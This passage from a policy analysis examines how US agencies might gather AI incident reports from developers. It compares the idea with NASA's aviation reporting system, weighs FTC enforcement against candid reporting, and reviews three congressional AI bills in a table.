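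Aviation regulators dealt with the same conflict by having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. NASA cannot punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, has agreed not to use the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way.

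A similar system for AI would be harder to run. There are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report might not hide who wrote it. A single AI incident could also harm far more people, which makes a promise not to punish harder to defend. And sending a copy of the report to NIST would not protect the developer if the FTC could still demand the developer's own copy.

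On balance, FTC enforcement probably discourages companies from being candid with the task force, mainly because they have no reliable promise about how officials will use their reports. The government could reduce the damage without giving up enforcement by protecting prompt reports of unintended incidents, punishing companies that hide them, and removing Ferguson from the group that receives the reports. The November offer goes a little way toward protecting prompt reports, but the task force has no power to make the promise binding.

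### What the bills in Congress would add

Only Congress can give the government a clear right to this information and decide who may use it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The regulator wouldn't have to wait until a consumer was injured, a foreigner invested or a company sold shares.

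| Proposal | Main difference | Effect on what the government would know |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations, but no fixed standard for judging a developer's safeguards |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Information on models before the public can use them, though perhaps not on models a company keeps for itself |
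| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | A chance to see internal models and incidents directly |

The SAFE AI Act is the most promising for the hypothetical model, because an evaluator working in a developer's offices could find out about a system the company never planned to release. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers a reason to prevent incidents and another reason to describe incidents cautiously.

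None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so developers would keep their state reporting duties. A regulator in the Commerce Department would be close to the people who already test models and to a voting member of CFIUS. But that wouldn't settle what officials may share with the NSA or CISA, or whether the FTC may use a report to build a case, so any final law should address both questions explicitly. Congress could also let the FTC share its existing files with other federal agencies by adding a single sentence to the law, because section 57b-2 gives way to any statute that authorizes such disclosure.
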